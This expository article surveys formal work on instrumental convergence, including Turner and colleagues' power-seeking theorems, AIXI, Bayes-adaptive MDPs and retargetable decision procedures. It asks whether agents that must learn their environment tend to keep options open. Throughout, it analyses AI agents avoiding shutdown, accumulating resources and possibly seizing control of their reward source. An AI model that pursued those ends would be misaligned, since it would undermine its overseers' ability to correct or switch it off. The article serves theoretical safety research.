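# Instrumental convergence for agents uncertain about their environment's dynamics

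## Power-seeking theorems and agents that must learn their environment

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that looks for a cure for cancer would each achieve more by staying switched on and having resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual wording in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the means that these two and later writers have proposed: self-preservation, protecting one's final goal from tampering, resources, information, cognitive self-enhancement and keeping options open. He observes that many of them are forms of power or ways to get it. For an agent that does not understand its environment, though, gaining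 information can conflict with keeping options open, because the agent may have to take an action to learn what it does, and some actions can't be undone.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, have proved versions of the instrumental convergence thesis as theorems. The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which shows that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open. The agents in these theorems act as if they knew exactly how their actions change the world. Real agents lack this knowledge, as do the idealised learners that theorists study under the name AIXI. Researchers have not settled whether, or in what form, the prediction of option-seeking holds for agents without it.

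Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording joins two claims: that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Thorstad doubts the inference because agents balance several goals at once. Ignorance of the environment gives a separate reason for doubt. Even if an exit would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, the agent will not head for it if it has no reason to think the exit exists.

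### The model behind the theorems

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Its transition function $T$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of an immediate one at $\gamma = 0.5$, and about nine tenths at $\gamma = 0.99$.

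A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value at a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the rule. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for reward function $R$, starting state $s$ and discount factor $\gamma$.

Turner and colleagues separate the goal from the dynamics. For a policy starting in state $s$, they list the expected number of visits to each state, discounting later visits, and call this list a visit distribution. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward of its state. The set $\mathcal F(s)$ contains the visit distributions of all policies from $s$, and it depends only on what the dynamics allow, not on rewards. In the theorems, "the agent's options" refers to this set.

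Their running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that has no exit. Going right leads through an entrance to a pair of connected states, and the agent can stay in either one indefinitely. Going left leads to a similar pair, but the agent can stay in only one of the two and must return to it one step after moving to the other. No path leads back to the start.

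How much better off is an agent in one of these places than in another, if we do not know what it is after? Turner and colleagues answer with a measure they call POWER. Let $\mathcal D$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula measures how well an optimal agent can do from $s$, averaged over goals drawn from $\mathcal D$. It subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

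Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state receives its reward $R$ at every step, for a total of $R/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the first $R$ leaves $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives $R$, so the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the average of $R$. In the right-hand pair, the agent can settle in whichever state has the higher reward. The same calculation gives the larger of two uniform draws, so POWER is 2/3 on average. The left-hand pair falls in between. From the state where it can stay, an agent that prefers the other state can visit it only every second step. The POWER of the state where it can stay is $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

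Each additional lasting choice increases POWER by less than the one before. The largest of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so a third choice raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, and a hundredth barely changes it.

### What "most reward functions" means

These POWER values depend on the goal distribution $\mathcal D$. If the only goal in $\mathcal D$ is to be in the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest POWER. A general theorem needs a definition of "most goals" that does not depend on the choice of distribution, and Turner and colleagues get one by shuffling rewards among states.

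The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging its values among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, whose orbits are formed by the same rearrangement. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the action with more options can never lose.

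The simplest orbit in the eight-state example comes from a goal that gives reward 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. It has eight members, one for each state that can hold the reward. Three members favour going left, where their reward lies, and three favour going right. One favours shutdown, and the one with the reward at the start favours no action. Three times as many members favour left as favour shutdown, and the same is true of right, but left and right tie. This definition of "most" includes ties, so it is weaker than the ordinary meaning.

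The tie breaks if the goal gives reward 1 to the left-hand state where the agent cannot stay, 0.8 to one of the right-hand states, and 0 to the others. A patient agent then goes right, because it averages 0.8 per step there and about 0.5 on the left, where it can collect the reward only every second step. If we swap the two rewards, it still goes right, where it averages 1 per step compared with 0.4 on the left. But whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards between the two sides makes right strictly better.

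Thorstad gives a numerical example in which the shutdown state is worth 3, the two left-hand states 2 each, the two right-hand states 1 each, and everything else 0. An agent with these values shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s instead makes it go left.

The first main result, Proposition 6.9, concerns a fork between two actions, $a$ and $a'$. Suppose the visit distributions open to the agent after $a$ include a relabelled copy of those open to it after $a'$, where the relabelling only swaps states in pairs. Suppose also that the agent has no other route into the regions the two actions lead to. Then, at every discount rate, $a$ is optimal for most reward functions, in this sense of "most", compared with $a'$. The same ordering holds for POWER if $a'$ leaves no way back to the fork. If $a$ also offers something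 extra that is strictly better under some goal, the reverse ordering does not hold. In the example, right is better than left for most goals, and either is better than shutdown for most goals.

Proposition 6.9 needs an exact copy, which few realistic environments contain. The second result, Corollary 6.14, requires less structure but covers only agents with no discounting, which maximise their average reward per step. If such an agent could stay for ever in a given state, and can reach at least one other state where it could do the same, then for most reward functions the optimal agent does not end up in the given state. It may still pass through that state. For example, a robot that tends not to idle for ever in the exact centre of a room may still cross the centre. But shutdown has no exit, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this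 with the video game Pac-Man. On a screen where going left means death and every other direction leaves thousands of possible long-run patterns of play, going left is not optimal for most reward functions. They also conjecture, extrapolating from the theorems without proof, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in the same environment.

How widely these results apply is disputed. Thorstad objects that a count over reshuffled goals does not show how an agent with one particular goal will behave. In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling its claims correct in a narrow technical sense but practically irrelevant to alignment. The mathematics holds despite these criticisms, and its assumptions about the agent's knowledge are a separate issue.

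### Where knowledge of the dynamics enters

Every step above used the transition function $T$. The option set $\mathcal F(s)$ comes from $T$, POWER is an average of best values over $\mathcal F(s)$, and whether one option set contains a copy of another also depends on $T$. So anyone applying the theorem must know the true dynamics to say which action keeps options open.

The theorems also assume that the agent's policy is optimal for the environment's true dynamics. The uncertainty that Turner and colleagues discuss is an onlooker's uncertainty about the agent's goal. They have in mind designers who know where a system will operate but not precisely which reward function it will have. In their model, neither the onlooker nor the agent is uncertain about what an action will do.

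In a small variation on their example, an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to shutdown, with POWER 1/2, and the other to the pair of states with two lasting choices, with POWER 2/3. Proposition 6.9 holds here, and the second door is optimal for most goals. But an agent that thinks each door is equally likely to lead to shutdown will compute the same expected value for both, whatever its goal. It will estimate the POWER behind either door as 7/12, halfway between the true figures. The theorem is still true of the optimal policy, but the agent is not following that policy. If the agent is instead 90 per cent sure which door is which, but wrong, it does worse than choosing at random. With uniform random rewards and a patient agent, it now takes the door to shutdown for two goals in three, because it expects to find more options there.

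The prediction can fail badly for an ignorant agent if it refers to the options the agent really has. It may well hold if it refers instead to the options the agent thinks it has, but then applying it requires knowing what the agent believes.

More general treatments keep this assumption. Tarsney drops the discounted sum of rewards and allows any utilities over final outcomes. He works with finite decision trees, in which some nodes are choices and others are chance events, and every branch of a chance event has a fixed probability. The agent picks the best available lottery, so it must know what the lotteries are. A modeller could represent uncertainty about the environment as the tree's first chance node, which is roughly how the Bayes-adaptive model treats learning. But it is far from clear that the theorems' symmetries would still hold in such a tree. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular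 randomness in an environment makes their similarity conditions hard to meet, and an agent's beliefs can introduce many irregular probabilities.

An agent with unknown dynamics doesn't know how likely each outcome of its actions is, though it may know its current state and its goal. This is easy to confuse with other kinds of ignorance. A gambler with fair dice faces known randomness, since the transition function already contains the odds, and the theorems cover this case. A card player who can't see the other hands knows the rules but not the full state; Turner and colleagues leave such partly observable environments to future work. A household robot that understands the kitchen but not what its owner wants for dinner faces an unknown goal.

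Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theory to include some agents that learn. They note that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal. Their result covers "retargetable" decision procedures, whose choices can be shifted by changing a setting such as the goal. Some of these procedures learn by interacting with an environment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the share of settings that lead to power-seeking as growing with the amount of power at stake. But retargetability is a property of a procedure's external behavior, and the result is general because it does not model what the learner believes or expects to find out. Studying how ignorance of the environment affects an agent's plans requires a model that includes the agent's beliefs.

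### An agent that has to learn

The standard way to build one is Bayesian. Start with a class of possible environments, each a complete account of how the world would respond to any course of action. One of them, which theorists call $\mu$, is the true one, and the agent does not know which. It begins with a prior, a weight $w(\nu)$ for each environment $\nu$ in the class, with the weights adding up to 1. As it acts and observes, it builds up a history $h$. After each step it raises the weight of environments that made the history likely and lowers the weight of the rest:

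$$w(\nu \mid h)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)},\qquad \xi(h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ assigns to the agent's observations so far, given its actions. The updated weights are the posterior. The weighted average $\xi$ is the mixture, and the agent plans as if the mixture were its environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that ordinary decision theory solves the problem when the true distribution is known, and that a Bayesian replaces an unknown distribution with a weighted mixture.

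An agent can pull a lever that opens a gate with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. The agent gives each environment weight 1/2, so under its mixture the gate opens with probability 0.5. If the agent pulls the lever and the gate opens, the weight of A rises to 0.9, and the mixture probability of success on the next pull becomes $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. A second success raises the weight of A to nearly 0.99.

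The first prediction, 0.5, is the same as for a lever known to work like a fair coin. But pulling the unknown lever changes what the agent expects and perhaps what it should do next, while the agent learns nothing from the coin-like lever, however often it pulls it. An agent that plans well will take this into account before acting.

Two features of the method matter a good deal to the arguments about instrumental convergence. First, an environment with prior weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the evidence. Second, until evidence comes in, an agent's beliefs about its environment depend entirely on its prior, so two agents with the same goal, in the same world and with equal reasoning ability, can act in opposite ways because they started with different weights. The theorems of Turner and colleagues have no prior over dynamics, so neither feature has a counterpart in them.

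### AIXI

One extreme response to the worry about zero weights is to leave no environment out. Hutter's agent AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares AIXI with AIMU, the optimal policy for a known computable environment. Turner and colleagues' agents closely resemble AIMU. AIXI differs from AIMU in not knowing its environment, but is otherwise just as rational.

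AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. This goes on until a final cycle $m$. Hutter writes the choice of action in one line, which is easier to follow in two parts. Let $x_t$ stand for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ together, $x_{1:m}$ for all of these up to the final cycle, and $a_{1:m}$ for all the actions. The first part gives a weight to each possible course of events:

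$$\xi(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the world. Given the agent's actions, $q$ outputs observations and rewards. The sum, which is AIXI's mixture, includes every program whose output would exactly match a given sequence of observations and rewards, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that conflict with what has already happened. Hutter explains that random environments need no separate treatment because a noisy environment is itself a mixture of deterministic ones.

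The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ are Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Simpler worlds get more weight, but every computable world gets some. A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, and there are infinitely many such machines. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, since one machine can imitate another with a fixed number of extra bits, but that the choice may matter more in practice. A few hundred extra bits could lead an agent early in its life to ignore a hypothesis it would otherwise take seriously.

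The second part of the formula is the plan:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\big(r_k+r_{k+1}+\cdots+r_m\big)\,\xi(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$$

The bracket holds the total reward from now to the end, and maxima and sums alternate in front of it. Each sum averages over what AIXI might observe next, and the maximum that follows picks the best action for each possible observation, so later actions can depend on things AIXI has not yet found out. This is why AIXI explores without a separate curiosity bonus. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, an action that reduces useful uncertainty raises expected later reward, and AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say that AIXI may explore for the value of information, which is the usual name for this effect.

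According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This does not guarantee that AIXI will do well in any particular environment, including ours.

Unlike the agents in the power-seeking theorems, AIXI knows neither the transition function nor the reward function. The reward function is part of the unknown environment, so AIXI receives a number each cycle and has to infer what produces it. It also has no list of states on which to define the sets $\mathcal F(s)$. Its environments need not be Markov, so the response to an action may depend on the entire history. To say that AIXI seeks POWER, one must first decide what counts as a state and whose estimate of the options to use. Authors differ on these choices.

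AIXI is defined mathematically, but no program can compute it. Hutter described it in 2012 as limit-computable, which would mean that some program could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's action that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI in its default form is not limit-computable, but that a version whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best possible is. Much cruder approximations run on ordinary computers. Hutter reports one that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

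AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game, who can try to work out what game it is but never has to think about the player. This complicates arguments about self-preservation, the most familiar of the convergent means, because such an agent can represent its own destruction only indirectly, through the observations and rewards it expects to follow. Genewein and colleagues point to recent work that extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment, though most arguments about AIXI's behaviour were made about the original version.

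There are four competing views of how an agent will behave if it must learn how its world works while pursuing its goal. On the first, uncertainty strengthens the case for option-seeking, because an agent that does not yet know which future will serve it best has more reason to keep several available. On the second, uncertainty makes agents seek knowledge, so experimentation is the convergent means, and options matter mainly for what they let the agent learn. On the third, a learner must also infer where its reward comes from, and a sufficiently capable one will take control of that source. On the fourth, no general prediction holds, because behaviour depends so heavily on the prior and on what the agent happens to have observed.

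## Planning while still learning how the world works

To compare these views, we need a model in which finding out how the world works is part of the agent's plan. AIXI is such a model, but its hypotheses include every computable environment, so nobody can work through even a small example by hand. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), from reinforcement learning, is a smaller model built on the same principle. The agent knows which states and actions exist but not which of several MDPs it is in, and it has a prior over them. The BAMDP's state includes everything the agent has observed, which turns a learning problem into a planning problem.

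Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba published the idea in a 1959 paper on adaptive control. James Martin's book on Bayesian decision problems followed in 1967, and Michael Duff's 2002 thesis covered how to compute solutions. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the definitions used below.

### Turning ignorance into chance

Write $\langle s,h\rangle$ for a BAMDP state. Here $s$ is the physical state, or place, and $h$ is the agent's history: every state, action and reward so far. The actions and the discount rate stay as they were. Let $w(M\mid h)$ be the posterior weight of MDP $M$ after history $h$. The reward for an action is whatever the agent expects under that posterior:

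$$\bar R(\langle s,h\rangle,a)=\sum_M w(M\mid h)\,R_M(s,a).$$

The action leads to a new place $s'$ and a new history $h'$, which is the old history with the action, the reward $r$ and the new place added at the end. The probability of this is again a weighted average, where $P_M(r\mid s,a)$ is the chance of that reward in $M$:

$$\bar T(\langle s',h'\rangle\mid\langle s,h\rangle,a)=\sum_M w(M\mid h)\,T_M(s'\mid s,a)\,P_M(r\mid s,a).$$

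The agent can compute both quantities from its prior and its history, so the BAMDP has no unknown dynamics. Its known transition probabilities already include the agent's uncertainty about the environment. In the example of the unknown lever, the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.82 after one success, and the BAMDP represents this rise as a fixed difference between the transitions of two states.

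The best achievable value then obeys the usual recursion for MDPs, named after Bellman:

$$\bar V^*(\langle s,h\rangle)=\max_a\Big[\bar R(\langle s,h\rangle,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',h'}\bar T(\langle s',h'\rangle\mid\langle s,h\rangle,a)\,\bar V^*(\langle s',h'\rangle)\Big].$$

The term on the right is the value at the *new* history $h'$, so the value of an action includes whatever the agent will later be able to do because of what it learned from the action. Lidayan and colleagues therefore say that the optimal policy must plan through its own learning. They also show that a policy's expected return in the BAMDP equals its return while learning in the real MDP, averaged over the prior. A policy for a BAMDP is therefore a learning algorithm, and the optimal policy, called Bayes-optimal, is the best learning algorithm for that prior.

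Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, trace Bellman's equation to three conditions. One is that some summary of the past, which the agent can update step by step, contains everything relevant to the next transition. If the dynamics are unknown, the current place is not such a summary, because two agents in the same place may have seen different things and should expect different results. Adding the history restores the recursion because the full history is always such a summary. The pair of place and posterior is also sufficient, and is usually much smaller.

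AIXI plans in a mixture of environments, which plays the same role as $\bar T$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an agent that plans this way for any countable class of environments.

### The caterpillar and the bush

A caterpillar hatches on a weed. Each time it eats there, it gets a reward of 21. A bush stands nearby, and each move between the two plants reduces the caterpillar's total reward by 5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, so the bush probably gives no reward, but with probability 0.1 it gives 150 each time the caterpillar eats there. The caterpillar can find out only by going to the bush and eating.

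Lidayan and colleagues work out the sums for a discount rate of 0.95. If the caterpillar eats the weed for ever, it collects $21/(1-0.95)=420$. If it tries the bush first, it pays 5 for the journey. One time in ten it then stays for a lifetime of good food, worth 3,000. Nine times in ten it gets an empty bite, pays 5 to go back, and eats the weed from then on. The expected total is

$$-5+0.95\Big[0.1\times\frac{150}{0.05}+0.9\Big(0-5\times0.95+0.95^2\times\frac{21}{0.05}\Big)\Big]\approx 600,$$

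so a Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes and looks. A less patient one does not, because the costs of looking come early and the benefits come late. The same formula at other discount rates gives:

| Discount rate | Eat the weed for ever | Try the bush first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 105 | 100.5 |
| 0.90 | 210 | 264 |
| 0.95 | 420 | 600 |

The two totals are equal at a discount rate of about 0.815. Below that, the caterpillar never tastes the bush, even if the bush is rich, and this choice is optimal given what it believes. The optimal policies in the power-seeking theorems don't leave rewards undiscovered in this way, because an agent that knows the dynamics has nothing to learn by exploring.

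Strictly, the caterpillar is uncertain about a reward rather than the dynamics. We can turn this into uncertainty about the dynamics without changing any of the numbers. We fix the reward at 150 for a mouthful of rich leaf and 0 for a mouthful of bare twig, and the caterpillar doesn't know which one it will get when it eats at the bush.

Many standard algorithms do not plan this way. Lidayan and colleagues model them as "certainty-equivalent" agents, which choose the best plan under their current beliefs and assume they will stick to it. Such an agent treats the bush as a plant worth 15 a bite, a tenth of 150. Since this is less than the weed's 21, it stays on the weed at any discount rate. Even if we put it on the bush, it would leave without taking a bite, because it values returning to the weed at 394 and a first bite at about 389 (the paper's appendix prints 369, but its formula gives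 389). The true value of that bite is 637, because the agent would change its plan after tasting.

### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state in two. With $h_0$ for the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything,

$$\bar V^*(\langle s,h\rangle)=\underbrace{\bar V^*(\langle s,h\rangle)-\bar V^*(\langle s,h_0\rangle)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{\bar V^*(\langle s,h_0\rangle)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

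The value of opportunity is what the agent's current location would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs. It is high near a known goal and low on an icy cliff edge. The value of information is how much the agent's experience has changed that value. Hours of watching random noise on a television lengthen the agent's history but add no value if nothing in them helps it earn more reward. Exploring a section of a maze and finding it empty adds value because the agent can narrow its search.

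In the caterpillar example, with a discount rate of 0.95, the bush has a value of opportunity of 637. If the caterpillar has tasted the bush and found it rich, its state is worth 3,000, so the value of its information is 2,363. If it found bare twigs, its state is worth 394, and the value of its information is minus 243. This value is negative because the news is bad, even though knowing it is useful. Averaged over what the agent might find, the value of information at a given place can't be negative, since the agent could always ignore the information. For a caterpillar already on the bush, the average is only about 18, because it could find out for itself with one bite. For a caterpillar on the weed, which would have to travel to find out, the same knowledge is worth 62.5 on average.

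Both components differ from POWER. The value of opportunity concerns one goal under many possible dynamics, whereas POWER concerns many goals under one known dynamics. Averaging the value of opportunity over goals would give a natural counterpart of POWER for an agent that does not know the dynamics. The 7/12 figure for the unmarked doors was such an average.

Engineers often add bonuses to an agent's reward to make it explore, and Lidayan and colleagues classify these bonuses by the kind of value they signal. One of them is empowerment, an older measure of how many options an agent has. It is the mutual information between the agent's action and the state that follows, or how much one could tell about the action from its result. Lidayan and colleagues place it among the bonuses that both attract agents towards information and repel them from places with poor opportunities, because it can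 be written as the difference between two terms. The first grows with the variety of actions the agent tries, which encourages exploration. The second penalises places where its actions stop having predictable effects, for example because a predator has caught it. Researchers had usually described empowerment as drawing agents to the middle of a room or a junction of hallways. But in experiments by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende with predators and flowing lava, it led agents to barricade themselves in or hide in a tiny corner, where few places were within reach. The two terms account for both kinds of behaviour. They also suggest that, for an agent in an uncertain world, "keeping options open" can mean trying varied actions or staying where actions have predictable effects, and that these aims can conflict.

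A bonus for keeping options open can also make an agent seek options for their own sake. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the Bayes-optimal policy unchanged only if it has the form $\gamma\phi(h')-\phi(h)$, where $\phi$ is some score of the history. In one experiment, agents had ten pulls on two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Agents trained with a direct bonus for pulling whichever lever had paid first kept pulling that lever, even if it was the worse one. Rewriting the bonus in the guaranteed form sped up training, and the agents still learned the best strategy. We therefore learn little about instrumental convergence when an agent trained with a direct bonus for options seeks them.

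### Knowing, learning and never learning

How much does an agent lose by having to learn? Compare three agents with the same goal and the same prior. Someone tells one of them at the start which MDP it is in. Another must learn, and does so in the Bayes-optimal way. The last follows a rule fixed in advance that depends only on its current place and takes no account of what it has seen. Their expected values always fall in this order:

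$$\sum_M w(M)\max_{\pi}V_M^{\pi}\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{\bar\pi}\sum_M w(M)\,V_M^{\bar\pi}\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{\pi}\sum_M w(M)\,V_M^{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ denotes a policy that depends only on the current state, and $\bar\pi$ one that can use the whole history. The informed agent follows the best policy for each MDP, so no learner can do better in any of them, and averaging over the prior preserves the inequality. The learner can copy any $\pi$ by ignoring its history, so it can do at least as well as the best $\pi$.

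For the caterpillar, the three values are 662.5, 600 and 420. A caterpillar that already knows whether the bush is rich goes there only when it is, which gives $0.9\times420+0.1\times2{,}845=662.5$. The gap of 62.5 between knowing and learning is the value lost to wasted journeys, and it equals the average value of information on the weed.

At the fork with two unmarked doors, the learner does no better than the agent with a fixed rule. If the agents are very patient and rewards are uniform random, the informed agent averages 3/4 per step because it can settle in the best of three states, while the other two both average 7/12. The learner finds out what is behind a door only by going through it, and then it can't go back to choose the other one. Learning has value only if some choice remains open afterwards, an idea economists developed in detail in work on irreversible investment.

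The ordering holds for every goal, and proving it doesn't require counting goals or shuffling rewards. In that respect it is firmer than the theorems about options, but it establishes less. Learning never lowers expected reward if the agent gives up no reward to learn. Usually it must give up some, and the inequality doesn't determine whether a given agent should. The guarantee also holds only under the agent's own prior. If the bush is in fact empty, the caterpillar that explores gets about 351, while the one that stays put gets 420. If nearly all bushes are empty and the caterpillar's prior is wrong about that, learning makes it worse off on average.

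### Do the power-seeking theorems carry over?

Turner and colleagues do not consider BAMDPs, but a BAMDP is an MDP with known dynamics, so their theorems might apply to it directly. The derivation below starts from their definitions and is not a published result.

"Most goals" means most ways of rearranging rewards among states, and a BAMDP state combines a place with a history. A rearranged goal might therefore reward the caterpillar for sitting on the weed only if it has visited the bush first. This is a difficulty because few of the goals that people worry about depend on history in this way.

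Counting such goals also gives no reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown. In these models, the same $k$ actions are available in every state. After shutdown they have no effect, but the history still records which one the agent took. There are therefore $k^T$ possible histories after $T$ steps of shutdown, and in a deterministic world there are just as many after $T$ steps of anything else. Each branch is a relabelled copy of every other, so as many goals favor shutdown as favor survival.

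Replacing the history with the posterior removes the recorded dummy actions. But suppose an agent can open a sealed envelope whose contents are irrelevant to anything it could do. The agent counts as having an extra option, because "here, having looked" and "here, not having looked" are different states that can have different rewards.

A better approach is to attach rewards to places, as ordinary goals do, and shuffle only those. Suppose the agent knows its goal and is uncertain only about the dynamics. For any learning policy $\bar\pi$, take the expected discounted visits to each place in each MDP and average them over the prior:

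$$\bar f^{\,\bar\pi}=\sum_M w(M)\,f_M^{\,\bar\pi}.$$

The policy's expected value is the sum of each entry in its averaged visit distribution multiplied by the reward of that place, as it was when the dynamics were known. Let $\bar{\mathcal F}_a$ be the set of averaged visit distributions for all learning policies that begin with action $a$, which represents the options the agent believes it has if it starts with $a$, and define $\bar{\mathcal F}_{a'}$ the same way for $a'$.

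Suppose that swapping certain places in pairs turns every member of $\bar{\mathcal F}_{a'}$ into a member of $\bar{\mathcal F}_a$. If $a'$ is strictly better for some goal, applying the same swap to that goal's rewards makes $a$ strictly better, because the agent can now get at least as much from $a$ as it could from $a'$ before, and no more from $a'$ than it could from $a$ before. Each goal for which $a'$ is better therefore has its own counterpart for which $a$ is better, so $a$ is better for at least as many goals as $a'$ is. The argument doesn't require states to recur or the number of histories to be finite. So option-seeking carries over to a Bayes-optimal learner, if "options" means the prior-averaged ones.

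The condition constrains the agent's prior beliefs as well as the environment. For example, an agent at the door of a building may not know how its two wings are laid out. If its beliefs about the wings are identical, except that it knows the east wing has one more room it could stay in, the condition holds and most goals favour going east. If its beliefs about the wings differ in other ways, the condition can easily fail.

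An agent must choose between a marked door, which leads to room X, and an unmarked door, which leads to room Y or room Z with equal probability. It cannot leave the room it enters. If the goal has one good room and two worthless ones, the unmarked door is better in two of the three arrangements. If the goal has two good rooms and one worthless one, the marked door is better in two of the three. "Most" requires that an action never lose in any orbit (the set of arrangements of one goal), so neither door is favoured. Adding choices behind the unmarked door does not settle the matter. If that door leads half the time to a hall with a hundred rooms to choose from, and a quarter of the time to each of two dead ends, the marked door is still better twice as often as the unmarked one for goals with a single bad place.

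Tarsney proves that even when the dynamics are known, no convergent instrumental goal, including power, ranks every pair of options an agent might face. He expects predictions based on such goals to be better for agents that have a chance of gaining near-absolute power. Uncertainty about the dynamics leaves more pairs unranked, because each irregular probability in the agent's prior can break a symmetry that the physical world has.

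Results about where an undiscounted agent ends up, such as Corollary 6.14, are also hard to apply here because they concern states in which the agent can stay forever, such as shutdown. In a BAMDP whose states contain full histories, no state leads back to itself, since even another step of shutdown lengthens the history. The agent therefore spends a vanishing share of its time in every state, and there are no permanent states for the corollary to compare.

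Including the agent's beliefs in the state can solve this problem in simple cases. If the possible MDPs are few and deterministic, each observation either rules some of them out or leaves the posterior unchanged. The posterior therefore changes only a limited number of times, after which a pair of place and posterior can recur, as it can for a caterpillar that has tasted the bush. With noisy observations, the posterior may keep changing forever, and the theorems for finite MDPs no longer apply. The swapping argument still works for the long-run share of time spent at each *place*, but it again depends on a prior with the right symmetry.

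### Decision procedures that can be redirected

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) instead studies decision-making procedures that can be redirected by changing their settings.

Let $\theta$ be the setting, for instance a reward function, and let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure ends with an outcome in the set $A$. A procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ with strength $n$ if there are $n$ rearrangements of the setting that satisfy three conditions. First, whenever a setting makes $A$ more likely than $B$, each rearrangement makes $B$ more likely than $A$. Second, the procedure accepts every rearranged setting. Third, different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even from different starting points. By the theorem, at least $n$ times as many settings in every orbit then favour $B$ as favour $A$.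 The proof counts settings, since each one that favours $A$ can be rearranged into $n$ others that favour $B$, and no two of the resulting settings are the same.

In their version of Pac-Man, the game can end in death, a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that maximises utility dies in two of the six cases and survives in four. So does an agent that minimises utility, and an agent that chooses at random but favours better outcomes gets roughly the same results. A satisficer, which chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3, is more likely to survive than die in two cases and equally likely to do either in the other four. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable.

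The theorem is general enough to cover an agent that picks among the three outcomes completely at random. Such an agent survives two times in three, although it has no goals. The theorem explains why outcomes that need survival are common, but it does not show that the agent pursues survival as a means to anything.

Some of the procedures learn from experience. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare and the player starts with five possible actions. The agent tries actions, mostly repeating the best so far and sometimes picking at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. They prove that this learner is retargetable from "down" to the other four actions with strength 4.

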